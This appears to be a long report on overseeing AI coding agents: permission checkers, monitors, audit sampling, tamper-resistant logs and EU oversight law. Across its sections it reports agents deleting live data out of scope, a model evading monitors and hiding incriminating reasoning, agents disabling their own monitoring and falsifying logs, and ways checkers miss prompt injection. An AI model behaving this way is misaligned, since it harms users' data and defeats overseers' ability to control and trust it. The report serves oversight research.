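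It is also uncertain how well new interfaces can preserve understanding. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested one that displays a live map of a project's parts and highlights those the agent has changed. Eight developers used the map along with a chat window, and eight used only the chat. Both groups completed all three tasks and scored similarly overall on a test of their understanding of the project. The developers with the map showed a better grasp of how the parts fit together, but found the work more mentally demanding and trusted the agent less. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Lower trust may even be an improvement if it makes people check more, but the study can't show whether the developers had been trusting the agent too much.

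## Can software do the watching?

Software can take over much of the monitoring. Automated checkers catch most plainly dangerous commands, which people who approve actions all day usually miss. The checkers do far worse when a command is ordinary and only its target is wrong, mainly because nobody has told them which targets are off limits.

### From a command to a verdict

With Claude Code's checker switched on, the deletion in the password story would go through a fixed series of steps until one of them produced a decision.

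First, ordinary software, without a language model, compares the command with any rules the user has written to allow, forbid or always ask about certain commands. These rules are predictable, but they match a command as written, so the same operation written another way can get past them. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule that allows any Python program stops applying while the checker is on, because it would let some of the riskiest commands skip the check. If no rule matches, the deletion goes to the checker, because it is neither a simple lookup nor an edit in the project folder.

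The checker starts with a quick judgement, in which a language model answers only yes or no to blocking the command and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, the command runs. If it is yes, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before giving a final answer. In Anthropic's March tests, the quick judgement alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and adding the slower one reduced this to 0.4%. But the slower judgement also allowed some actions that the quick one had rightly blocked, which raised the miss rate on real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses to keep the agent usable. In 400 ordinary actions, an agent would run into about 34 false blocks with the quick judgement alone, compared with one or two when the slower one is added.

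When the final decision is to block a command, Claude Code doesn't run it and tells the agent why, usually by naming the rule the command broke. It also tells the agent to look for a safer way to do the job, not for a way around the block. In the password story, the agent might then set up a separate test database. The user gets a notification and can still approve the blocked command.

After repeated blocks, Claude Code requires the user to approve actions by hand again. This return to human judgement is usually missing where the agent is most autonomous, when a script starts it with nobody at the keyboard. In March, the software ended such a run after too many blocks, but according to the current documentation, it refuses the action and lets the agent carry on.

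Long runs also weaken limits that the user states in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the checker blocks attempts to upload code, even if its default rules would allow them. But it finds that limit by rereading the conversation before each decision. When a session gets too long, Claude Code condenses the older messages, and the limit can be lost. A written rule that forbids the command doesn't have this problem.

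Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes the checker in Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. Before deciding, the checker can open files, such as a script the agent wants to run. It blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Gomes and McPeak also gave the checker the same case many times. When its decisions were inconsistent, such as six allowing the action and four blocking it, they usually found that their instructions were unclear.

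### Software that reads whole sessions

Background monitoring software has more information to work with than a checker but less control over the agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. It looks for signs that an agent has misunderstood its instructions when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. The agent doesn't wait for the system, so an action may be complete before the system raises an alert. Depending on how a developer's software connects to the model, the system can stop the conversation or only send the alert. Stopping the conversation doesn't undo completed actions, and OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential ones.

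The two kinds of software can catch different things. Claude Code's checker doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so an agent can't use harmless-sounding reasoning to get a harmful command past it. A monitor that reads the reasoning may detect a bad intention behind actions that each look innocent.

AI companies use both software and people to monitor their own agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual process for reviewing sessions afterwards: software flags suspicious sessions, further filters discard some of them, and people examine the rest. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI's system had analysed tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them because of deliberate tests, and none triggered the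 highest level.

A low number of alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed things. Companies test the monitor on invented sessions in which an agent does something harmful. But GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitor flags these sessions, not how often they pass the later filters and reach a person. If the monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters keep 60% of those and reviewers recognise 80% of what they see, the system catches 43% of attacks. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every session that employees had independently reported, but this is weak evidence that it catches subtle cases if employees notice only the obvious ones.

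### The case for the checker

The checker did better in both Anthropic's experiment with testers and its comparison of flagged sessions. In the flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of those with the checker and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Harm was less common with the checker at every level of severity.

But this was not a randomized trial, and the result could reverse if the software flagged the two kinds of session at different rates. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 1 in 300 sessions with the checker, serious harm would be more common with the checker, at 80 sessions per million compared with 63. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates.

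Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has also tested the checker by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the attacks that the checker missed with Anthropic, which revised the checker. Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The revised checker caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied while revising the checker, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence of progress.

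In another test, a company called Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read, a technique known as prompt injection. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models running with the checker, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the checker had almost nothing left to prevent. The difference was larger in Codex, where 19% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and no reviewer, compared with 5.8% with OpenAI's AI reviewer.

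A checker also lets an agent do more, which could cancel out some of the benefit. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. In the experiment with testers, the share of dangerous commands that got through fell from 86% to 11%, so agents would have to attempt about eight times as many such commands before users were worse off. That seems unlikely, since business users who adopted the checker submit only about 25% more sets of code changes than others.

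### Ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target

All these tests involved attacks, serious harm or plainly dangerous commands. The results differ when an agent takes an ordinary action on something it should have left alone.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear goal and unclear limits. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 81% of the out-of-scope ones were not blocked. Over a third of the 253 never reached the automated checker because they were edits to files inside the project. Agents often made such edits when the command they expected to use wasn't available. The checker allowed 70% of the out-of-scope actions it did examine.

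In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 requests in a larger study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The requests involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files or branches of code. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change for each request.

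One request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved the action.

Across all the requests, Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. Qwen Code's and Codex's checkers blocked a larger share of permitted actions than of forbidden ones, though the samples were small and the difference could be due to chance.

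These figures are less bad than they sound, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Even a careful person with only that information would have had to guess. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence stating the limits to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain user, project and environment. They then submitted the same recorded actions to the checkers again, without running the actions.

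| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which rarely happens when a company just makes a checker stricter or more lenient. The first column also shows that the verdicts are unstable when the limits are missing. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

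These results are compatible with the 89% catch rate because the two tests measure different abilities. A checker can recognise a plainly dangerous command from its text, without knowing much about the user. But a command to cancel job 4127 looks the same whether the job belongs to the user or to a colleague. Claude Code's checker missed 11% of the first kind of command and 54% of the second, though the second figure fell to 8% once someone had stated the limits.

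A checker's performance in daily use depends on the mix of cases it handles. The study's requests were deliberately vague, so the miss rate of 54–93% is not a good estimate for ordinary work. When a request named its target, the agents almost never tried anything out of scope. But agents do make mistakes about targets in practice. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. The deletion of the session table was the same kind of mistake.

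### Why a better model isn't enough

Yang and colleagues tried a more capable checker, sending the original requests to a stronger model from each company. Misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever it was asked for the slower judgement, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

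More information didn't help by itself either. When nine models took the same test, their overall miss rate was 58% if they were given only the request and the agent's commands. It was 62% if they were also given the results of those commands, and 59% if they were given both the results and the owner of each target. Identifying a file as Alex's doesn't help a checker that wasn't given the rule that only Sam's files may be deleted.

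The same information became useful once the request stated the limits. The miss rate was 9% with the commands alone, 2% with their results and 1% with the details of each target. The improvement was greatest for commands that cancelled a job by its number, because only the earlier results showed whose job it was. Claude Code and Qwen Code withhold those results to protect their checkers from hostile text, but this also hides information that could help the checkers catch such commands.

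Even a checker that knows the limits and recognises a breach may let the action through. Codex's AI reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. A company that wants its limits to be absolute has to say so in the reviewer's rules.

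Stating the limits in an extra sentence helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. Under the original requests, agents changed something they shouldn't have in 13 to 54 of the 128 tasks, depending on the product. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks in each product with that sentence added, no agent attempted an out-of-scope action.

However, the researchers took the extra sentences from the answer key, so those sentences were complete and correct. Real users forget things, and nobody has tested how well a checker works when it is given only half of the limits. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules in advance mostly chose "ask", which puts off the decision. A user may also not realise that a limit needs stating. The developer in the password story would probably not have thought to write "don't delete the live customers' sessions" in a request about a login bug.

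### Running the command to see what it does

A command's text can also hide its effect. Programmers often type `make clean` to remove temporary files, but the command runs whatever instructions are in a file called the Makefile. It may delete a folder of temporary files in one project, and the source code and its whole history in another. A checker that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

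Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a checker called Caper that runs each command before judging it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, then runs the command. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which network connections it attempted, and gives a language model a short report. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent sees the output. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

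To test Caper, the researchers hid a harmful step inside a tool that the agent had a good reason to run. For each of 102 such tasks, they made a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35–94% with six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1% of the safe versions. The checkers that judged only text tended to block both versions because they looked identical.

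This method works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox. Nobody can take back an email or restore a record on someone else's server, so Caper switches the network off and reports any attempt to connect. In the password story, Caper would have reported an attempt to reach the live database, which might have stopped the deletion. But an agent whose job is to repair the live database couldn't do it with the network off.

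Simon Willison has a related worry about Claude Code's checker. An agent could follow a project's instructions to download files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper could steal data. Willison can't see how any version of the checker would protect against that. Caper would detect the helper's connection, but a harmless helper would also need a connection to download the files.

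### Nine real alerts and a hundred false ones

A checker or monitor also has to classify harmless actions correctly, and there are many of them. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful, and monitoring software catches 89% of the harmful ones but raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 8.9 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
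| Total | 108.8 | 9,891.2 | 10,000 |

That gives about 9 true alerts and 100 false ones, so roughly one alert in twelve is real. At ten minutes per alert, a person would need about 18 hours to investigate them all.

As agents get better, a smaller share of alerts are real. If an unattended agent takes 2,000 actions a day, each with a 1 in 4,000 chance of harm, the same software would raise about 20 false alarms a day and find a real problem roughly every other day. Only one alert in 46 would be real. A reviewer who has dismissed the last forty alerts may not read the next one closely, much like a developer who has approved the last fifty prompts.

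Still, one bad action in twelve is much better than the one in a thousand a person would see when approving every action. Whether it is good enough depends on the reviewer. If the software found 8.9 of the 10 bad actions, a reviewer who stopped 60% of those, the same rate as people who judged every action in Yan's experiment, would catch 5.3.

Cybersecurity teams already work this way, with discouraging results. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, write that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff at security monitoring centres. Alerts about agents may take longer to judge, because the reviewer often needs to know the business. For example, only someone who understands lending rules can judge whether an agent's decision to reject a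 bank's new customer was defensible.

False alarms do less damage when a checker blocks the action and leaves the agent to find another way. Nobody has to investigate, and the agent may lose only a few seconds. So it makes sense to let software block actions automatically where the agent can easily try something else, and to save staff for alerts that need a decision. But because nobody investigates, wrong blocks can go unnoticed. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions included a block. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the checker is useful, but it doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct.

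Each extra rule in a checker adds its own false alarms. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 23 rules that block an action or ask the user about it, such as a rule against permanently deleting data. Beno works for a company that sells such a checker, and used invented actions because customers' data is private. A fast model called Jev, given a one-sentence definition of each rule, wrongly applied a rule 2.5% of the time. Every action has to pass all 23 rules, so if the errors were independent, 44% of harmless actions would trigger at least one. The actual figure was 31%, presumably because several rules tended to misfire on the same action.

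Beno then added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover. With these, Jev interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 31%, and detected 98% of hazards, up from 89%. As in the study of three products, clearer limits reduced both kinds of error. The examples also helped when a model judged new kinds of task, although Jev still interrupted 6.7% of harmless actions in those tasks.

### What constant checking costs

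Software can now check single actions cheaply. With Beno's longer rules, Jev typically answered in 0.12 seconds and cost $0.46 per thousand requests. Checking all 10,000 actions in the example would therefore cost $4.60, which could easily be less than the cost of ten minutes of one reviewer's time.

Reading whole sessions and reasoning about them is more expensive. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agents. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company "with significant compute cost", but it doesn't publish a figure.

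Companies can reduce the cost by checking everything quickly and only the doubtful cases thoroughly, as Claude Code does. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's filters for harmful chatbot answers, which used to add 23% to computing costs. A two-step design cut this to about 1%.

Running the thorough check only on actions the quick check flags saves work but limits accuracy. If the quick check misses 6.6% of harmful actions, the whole system will miss at least 6.6% of them, however good the thorough check is.

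### What the agent and its monitor both miss

An agent and its checker are rarely independent, so the checker is more likely to make a mistake when the agent has made one. In the study of three products, the agent attempted to delete a colleague's files because nobody had said they were off limits, and the checker approved the deletion for the same reason. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss only 1% if they were independent, but they miss more when their mistakes overlap in this way.

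Using a different model as the checker solves only part of this, because it can correct faulty reasoning but can't supply a limit that nobody wrote down. Qwen Code used the same model to act and to check, so the checker may well have repeated the agent's errors of judgement. But when Yang and colleagues tried models from several companies on the original requests, even the one that best separated good actions from bad missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the permitted ones.

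Missing text has a similar effect. Beno cut 20 very long actions down to their first 16 kilobytes, as a company might do to save money. Ten models that had caught every hazard in the full versions each caught only 65% of them in the shortened ones. Using three of these models to check one another would not have helped, because none of them received the text that contained the missed hazards.

A monitor that reads the agent's explanations can also repeat the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly writes that a database contains only test data, a monitor that accepts this will approve deleting the database. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's messages before the monitor sees the session. In its tests, the monitor did worse on cases of overreach when it could read those messages and the results of earlier actions. Without that information, however, the monitor may have no way to find out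 whether the database is live. In one such case, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the monitor.

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning depend on the agent writing down what it is doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage undetected, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. Astra also broke safety and security limits less often than its predecessor in ordinary tests, so a company may face fewer bad actions but have more trouble detecting them.

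Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring during routine work, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported in October. To guard against this, Claude Code's default rules classify an agent's attempts to change its own permissions or rewrite its stored session record as actions to block.

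## What do logs and later audits add?

Approval, automated checks and live monitoring only work if a person or a program recognises a problem within seconds or minutes. An auditor can spend a day on one session, ask the user what they meant, and compare the session with others. But an audit comes too late to prevent the actions it reviews, and an auditor with a poor log may be unable to tell what happened.

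### What a useful log holds

For the deletion in the password story, a useful log would answer these questions:

| Question | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The developer's account and the request to fix the login bug |
| What had they authorised? | Changes to the app's code, with no mention of the live database |
| What did the agent see? | The failing tests and the errors about old session records |
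| What did it do? | The full deletion command, the time and the address of the database |
| What was the effect? | 48,000 session records gone from the live service |
| Which agent delegated to which? | None; one agent did the whole job |

If a log leaves out one important detail, an auditor can be unable to work out what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned. In another of its examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around a rule. A log may also show that one agent called an outside service, but not that another agent had delegated the job to it.

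The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a draft that sets a minimum for what agent logs should record (IETF, 2026). The minimum covers the agent's identity, the user it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision to allow or refuse it, and an identifier that connects related events. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that this leaves out the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A company could meet the minimum and still be unable to say where an agent had sent a customer list.

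Good records make a large difference to auditors. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three AI models try to identify the fault in a series of coding jobs. The models succeeded in 74–91% of runs when they had the agent's log, but in at most 17% when they had only the finished code. Outsiders often have only the finished code. Of the 24 systems for automating scientific research that Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

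A detailed log is much easier to keep for an agent than for an employee, because software can write it automatically. Nian and colleagues measured the delay from a system that checks each action and makes a protected record of it. The system typically added 8.3 milliseconds per action, or about three seconds over 400 actions.

### Why the log should be outside the agent's reach

An agent that can change its own log can hide what it did. The non-profit METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, relying on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries, mostly as small tests.

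A log can also be wrong without anyone tampering with it. The software that runs an agent and carries out its commands, often called a harness, usually writes the log too. Dai and colleagues examined 16 harnesses, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, rejects a reply if the model asks for several actions at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs had gaps from rejected replies, and nothing in those logs revealed the gaps.

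A hash chain is a common way to protect a log. Each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so if someone edits an old entry, the codes no longer match. But a hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14, and the hash chain didn't flag any of the 28 logs.

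They also kept a second log outside the harness. It recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a stricter test, with the rules for comparison fixed in advance, this method detected 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. Reading a log on its own worked much worse. In a separate test, the model best at telling altered logs from clean ones detected 49% of the alterations, and a panel of people detected 37%.

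These were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so the figures may not hold for an agent that runs overnight. The second log also needs protection from whoever runs it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a system for authorising agents' actions that uses a hash chain and would let an outside party hold a copy of the latest hash. The paper explains that someone with full access could rewrite every entry and recompute the whole chain, and only an outside copy would reveal the change.

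Zhao uses an invented firm to show how separate records can settle a dispute. The firm says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway each keep a log. For one email, all three logs match. The server recorded a person's approval, and four seconds later the gateway delivered the approved attachment to the approved recipient. For another, the agent's log contains a click in its own chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim. For a third, the server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can tell whether a person approved the email.

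To confirm the claim, an auditor would have to match every email. Even then, the records can't show what the person understood when they approved it.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues discuss three measures that would help people outside a session find out what an agent is doing:

- **Agent identifiers** mark a message, payment or other output as the work of an AI agent, and may specify which one. They can point to an "agent card" that lists the agent's permissions, tools and the people responsible for it.
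- **Real-time monitoring** flags problems as they happen, so that the company running the agent can step in.
- **Activity logs** store what went into and came out of the agent, so that people can investigate later.

Real-time monitoring, logs and later audits each make up for something the others lack. Real-time monitoring is best at enforcing clear rules, such as a spending limit, because it has to detect problems immediately. It can work without stored data, just as a chat service can delete an abusive message without keeping a history of the conversation.

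Logs are better for problems that emerge slowly. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire. Each rejection might look fair on its own, and a bias might appear only when someone compares hundreds of decisions made over several years.

Identifiers help people connect records held in different places. If a bank receives complaints about a scam involving an AI agent, its log records the payments but not the instructions behind them. If each payment carried an identifier for the agent, a regulator could find the company running it and ask the company to investigate or shut the agent down.

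All three measures are harder to apply when people run downloadable models on their own computers, because no company is running the model and able to attach an identifier or keep a log. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could help oversee large deployments of this kind, but a single agent on a home computer would be easy to miss.

### Steps that look harmless on their own

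A company that provides a model to other businesses may see an agent's work only in pieces. Suppose someone is using an agent to steal a customer list. One request is for a database query that lists customers, another is to compress a file, and a third is for a script that uploads files to a storage account. Programmers make all of these requests every day, so even a careful reviewer who reads each one separately has no reason to suspect a theft.

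Anthropic can reliably group requests into sessions in Claude Code, but not in its public API. For API requests, it often can't tell what happened afterwards either, such as whether a financial trade that Claude ordered went through.

A request can include earlier parts of the conversation, but the customer's software controls how much to include and may divide a job among several agents or providers. Sampling is also much less useful when the auditor can't group requests into sessions. If an auditor looks at 5% of requests at random, the chance of seeing all three steps of the theft is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If the auditor could look at 5% of whole sessions, the chance would be 1 in 20.

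Honest customers could solve the problem by attaching the same session identifier to every request, but a thief could use a new identifier for each step or send each step to a different provider. The company whose data is at risk and the storage service may then be better placed to notice, since the company can log everything the agent does in its database and the storage service can see the upload. Anthropic calls for industry-wide research on ways to link requests without invading users' privacy.

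### What auditing one session in twenty can find

Even with complete logs of whole sessions, people can rarely read them all. Suppose a company gives each session a 5% chance of an audit, and the auditor always recognises a certain fault. If the fault is present in n sessions, the chance of finding it at least once is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of finding a fault is 5% if it occurs in a single session, about 64% if it occurs in 20 sessions, and 95% if it occurs in 59. If the auditor recognises the fault only half the time, the chance of finding it in 20 sessions falls to 40%.

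Random audits are therefore much better at finding an agent's habits than its rare mistakes. If a coding agent often deletes records to make its tests pass, an auditor will probably find an example soon. The company can then restore the data, add a rule against such deletions and search older logs for other cases. A random audit will probably miss an agent that deletes records only once. In the password story, customers' complaints would prompt someone to look up the right session, but a quiet leak of customer data might produce no complaints.

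An agent's bad habit can also do a lot of damage before an audit finds it. With a 5% audit rate, an average of 19 faulty sessions go by before the first one is selected. If the fault is a badly written test, someone can fix all 20. But if the agent sent a different customer's medical records to a stranger each time, 20 customers have already lost their privacy, and the audit can only help prevent further leaks. Doubling the audit rate would reduce the average to 9, but preventing all of the leaks would take a check before the records are sent or tighter access to them.

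An audit can still establish who was responsible. In the password story, the log would show that the developer never asked for the deletion and that a coding agent had access to live data, which would direct attention to whoever had granted that access. The log might not explain why the agent mistook live records for test data. According to The Decoder, METR argues that outside investigators need not only complete transcripts but also the ability to interview staff and run the models themselves to see whether the behaviour recurs.

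### Choosing sessions at random or by risk

A company can get more out of the same number of audits by choosing sessions where a fault would matter most. Suppose it runs 1,000 sessions a month and can audit about 50. In 100 of the sessions, the agent had access to live customer data, so the company classes them as high-risk. These are the chances of finding a fault, again with an auditor who always recognises it:

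| How the company uses its 50 audits | Fault in one high-risk session | Fault in one other session | Fault in 20 other sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 5% | 5% | 64% |
| All on high-risk sessions | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 on high-risk sessions, 10 on the others | 40% | 1% | 20% |

Concentrating audits on high-risk sessions, which are a tenth of the total, makes a serious one-off fault in those sessions ten times as easy to find. The company finds more one-off faults overall as long as more than a tenth of them occur in that group, so this approach helps even if the company is fairly bad at predicting where faults will occur.

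But the company learns nothing about the other 900 sessions, so a fault there could continue indefinitely. People who know the rule can also avoid review, for example by splitting a large payment into several small ones. GovAI describes a review process at AI companies in which software flags suspicious sessions for people to read. This process has the same weakness, because nobody reads a harmful session that the software fails to flag.

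Random audits test the risk rule. If auditors keep finding serious faults in sessions that the company considered safe, the rule is wrong. Random audits also give a rough estimate of how common a fault is across all sessions. After 50 random audits with no faults, the company can be about 95% confident only that the fault affects fewer than 6% of sessions, which could still be nearly 60 a month. Most companies would do well to use most of their audits on high-risk sessions and keep some random ones.

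### Logs hold other people's data

The most serious objection to fuller logs is that they contain private information. An agent that manages someone's email reads messages from friends, doctors and colleagues, who may not know the agent exists. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agents will be nearly the same as information about the person. Information about the agents may also be easier to collect, because a few companies run many of them. Those companies or governments could use it for surveillance.

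Some of this data doesn't need to be in the log. For example, the IETF draft advises services to log a shortened code in place of each access token, which works like a temporary password. But auditors often need the private data. To judge whether an agent should have sent an email, they have to know what the email contained.

One way to protect individuals' privacy is to analyse logs only in aggregate, as Anthropic did in its study of agents. Its software sorted the actions into groups and dropped any group with too few actions or customers. As a result, a dangerous use that only one customer has thought of would disappear from the results.

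Another option is to keep full logs but limit access to them. Chan and colleagues suggest that most people should see only statistics or records without names, and that an investigator should need a compelling reason, and perhaps an independent party's approval, to see identifiable records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that encrypts its contents by default and lets the owner disclose one event at a time. Disclosing single events works well for a complaint about a particular email, but less well for finding problems nobody has suspected yet, because the auditor has to know which records to ask for. Sensitive data also remains in storage, where a thief or a government may get hold of it.

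Companies can also delete logs quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a Google arrangement that kept them for only 72 hours. Quick deletion leaves less for a thief to steal, but also less for an auditor to examine. A company that keeps logs for 72 hours and audits its agents at the end of a 30-day month has lost the logs for 90% of that month. The hiring agent's bias would be impossible to find this way. Short retention may also conflict with legal duties to keep records.

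As a compromise, *aiAuthZ* erases the private contents of each entry after a set period but keeps proof that the agent requested an action and that the system allowed or refused it. An auditor could still count how often the system had allowed the agent to use a database, but might no longer be able to tell whether it should have. In the password story, the remaining record might show that the agent ran a command on the live database, but not that the command deleted anything.

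## How much of each kind of supervision should an agent get?

Lawmakers, researchers and companies have proposed ways to match an agent's supervision to its risks. Most treat autonomy as one reason for more oversight, but they disagree about what else should count and how much of that oversight people have to do themselves.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires oversight of a high-risk AI system to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". So if two such systems carry the same risks in the same setting, the more autonomous one needs more oversight. But the article gives no rule for weighing autonomy against the other two factors when they call for different amounts of oversight.

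"High-risk" is a legal category that covers AI in certain regulated products and AI for use in eight areas, including education, employment and the justice system. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that agents aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants probably is, but the coding agent in the password story probably isn't, even though it logged out every customer.

For systems in this category, Article 14 mostly requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, keep in mind that people tend to rely on such systems too much, override its output and stop it safely. A company could provide all of these abilities without having anyone approve the system's actions.

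The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

*Article 12* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system has become dangerous or changed substantially, and help its provider and the company using it monitor how it works. The article lists the minimum contents of logs for biometric systems, such as the database searched and the people who checked the match. For other systems, it gives only the purposes, so a provider has to work out which details an auditor would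 need.

A company using a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The same minimum applies to providers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Deleting these logs after 72 hours to protect privacy would therefore break the rules, unless another law, such as data protection law, required it.

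None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were running late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the eight areas of use and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore release a hiring agent in 2026 and stay outside the rules for years. It isn't clear whether replacing the agent's model with a newer one would count as a significant change.

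*Regulating AI Agents* also finds that the Act doesn't clearly oblige customers to put a provider's oversight measures into practice. Providers must design their systems for oversight and tell customers how to carry it out. Customers must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if it becomes dangerous. A provider could recommend constant supervision of an agent, and the customer could appoint one trained employee who checks a dashboard every morning.

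### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has no legal force but deals with agents directly. In its principle on human oversight, it states that people can't approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of actions. Its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries include academics, government institutes, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who have a commercial interest in lighter approval rules.

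They recommend instead that people make decisions at certain points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. A company can combine these approvals with live monitoring, batch review, and help from other AI systems. If the agent proves reliable, the company can relax its approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

To choose the points, they cite four triggers from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority:

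- a high-stakes decision
- an irreversible action
- behaviour that is unusual for the agent
- a limit that the user has set

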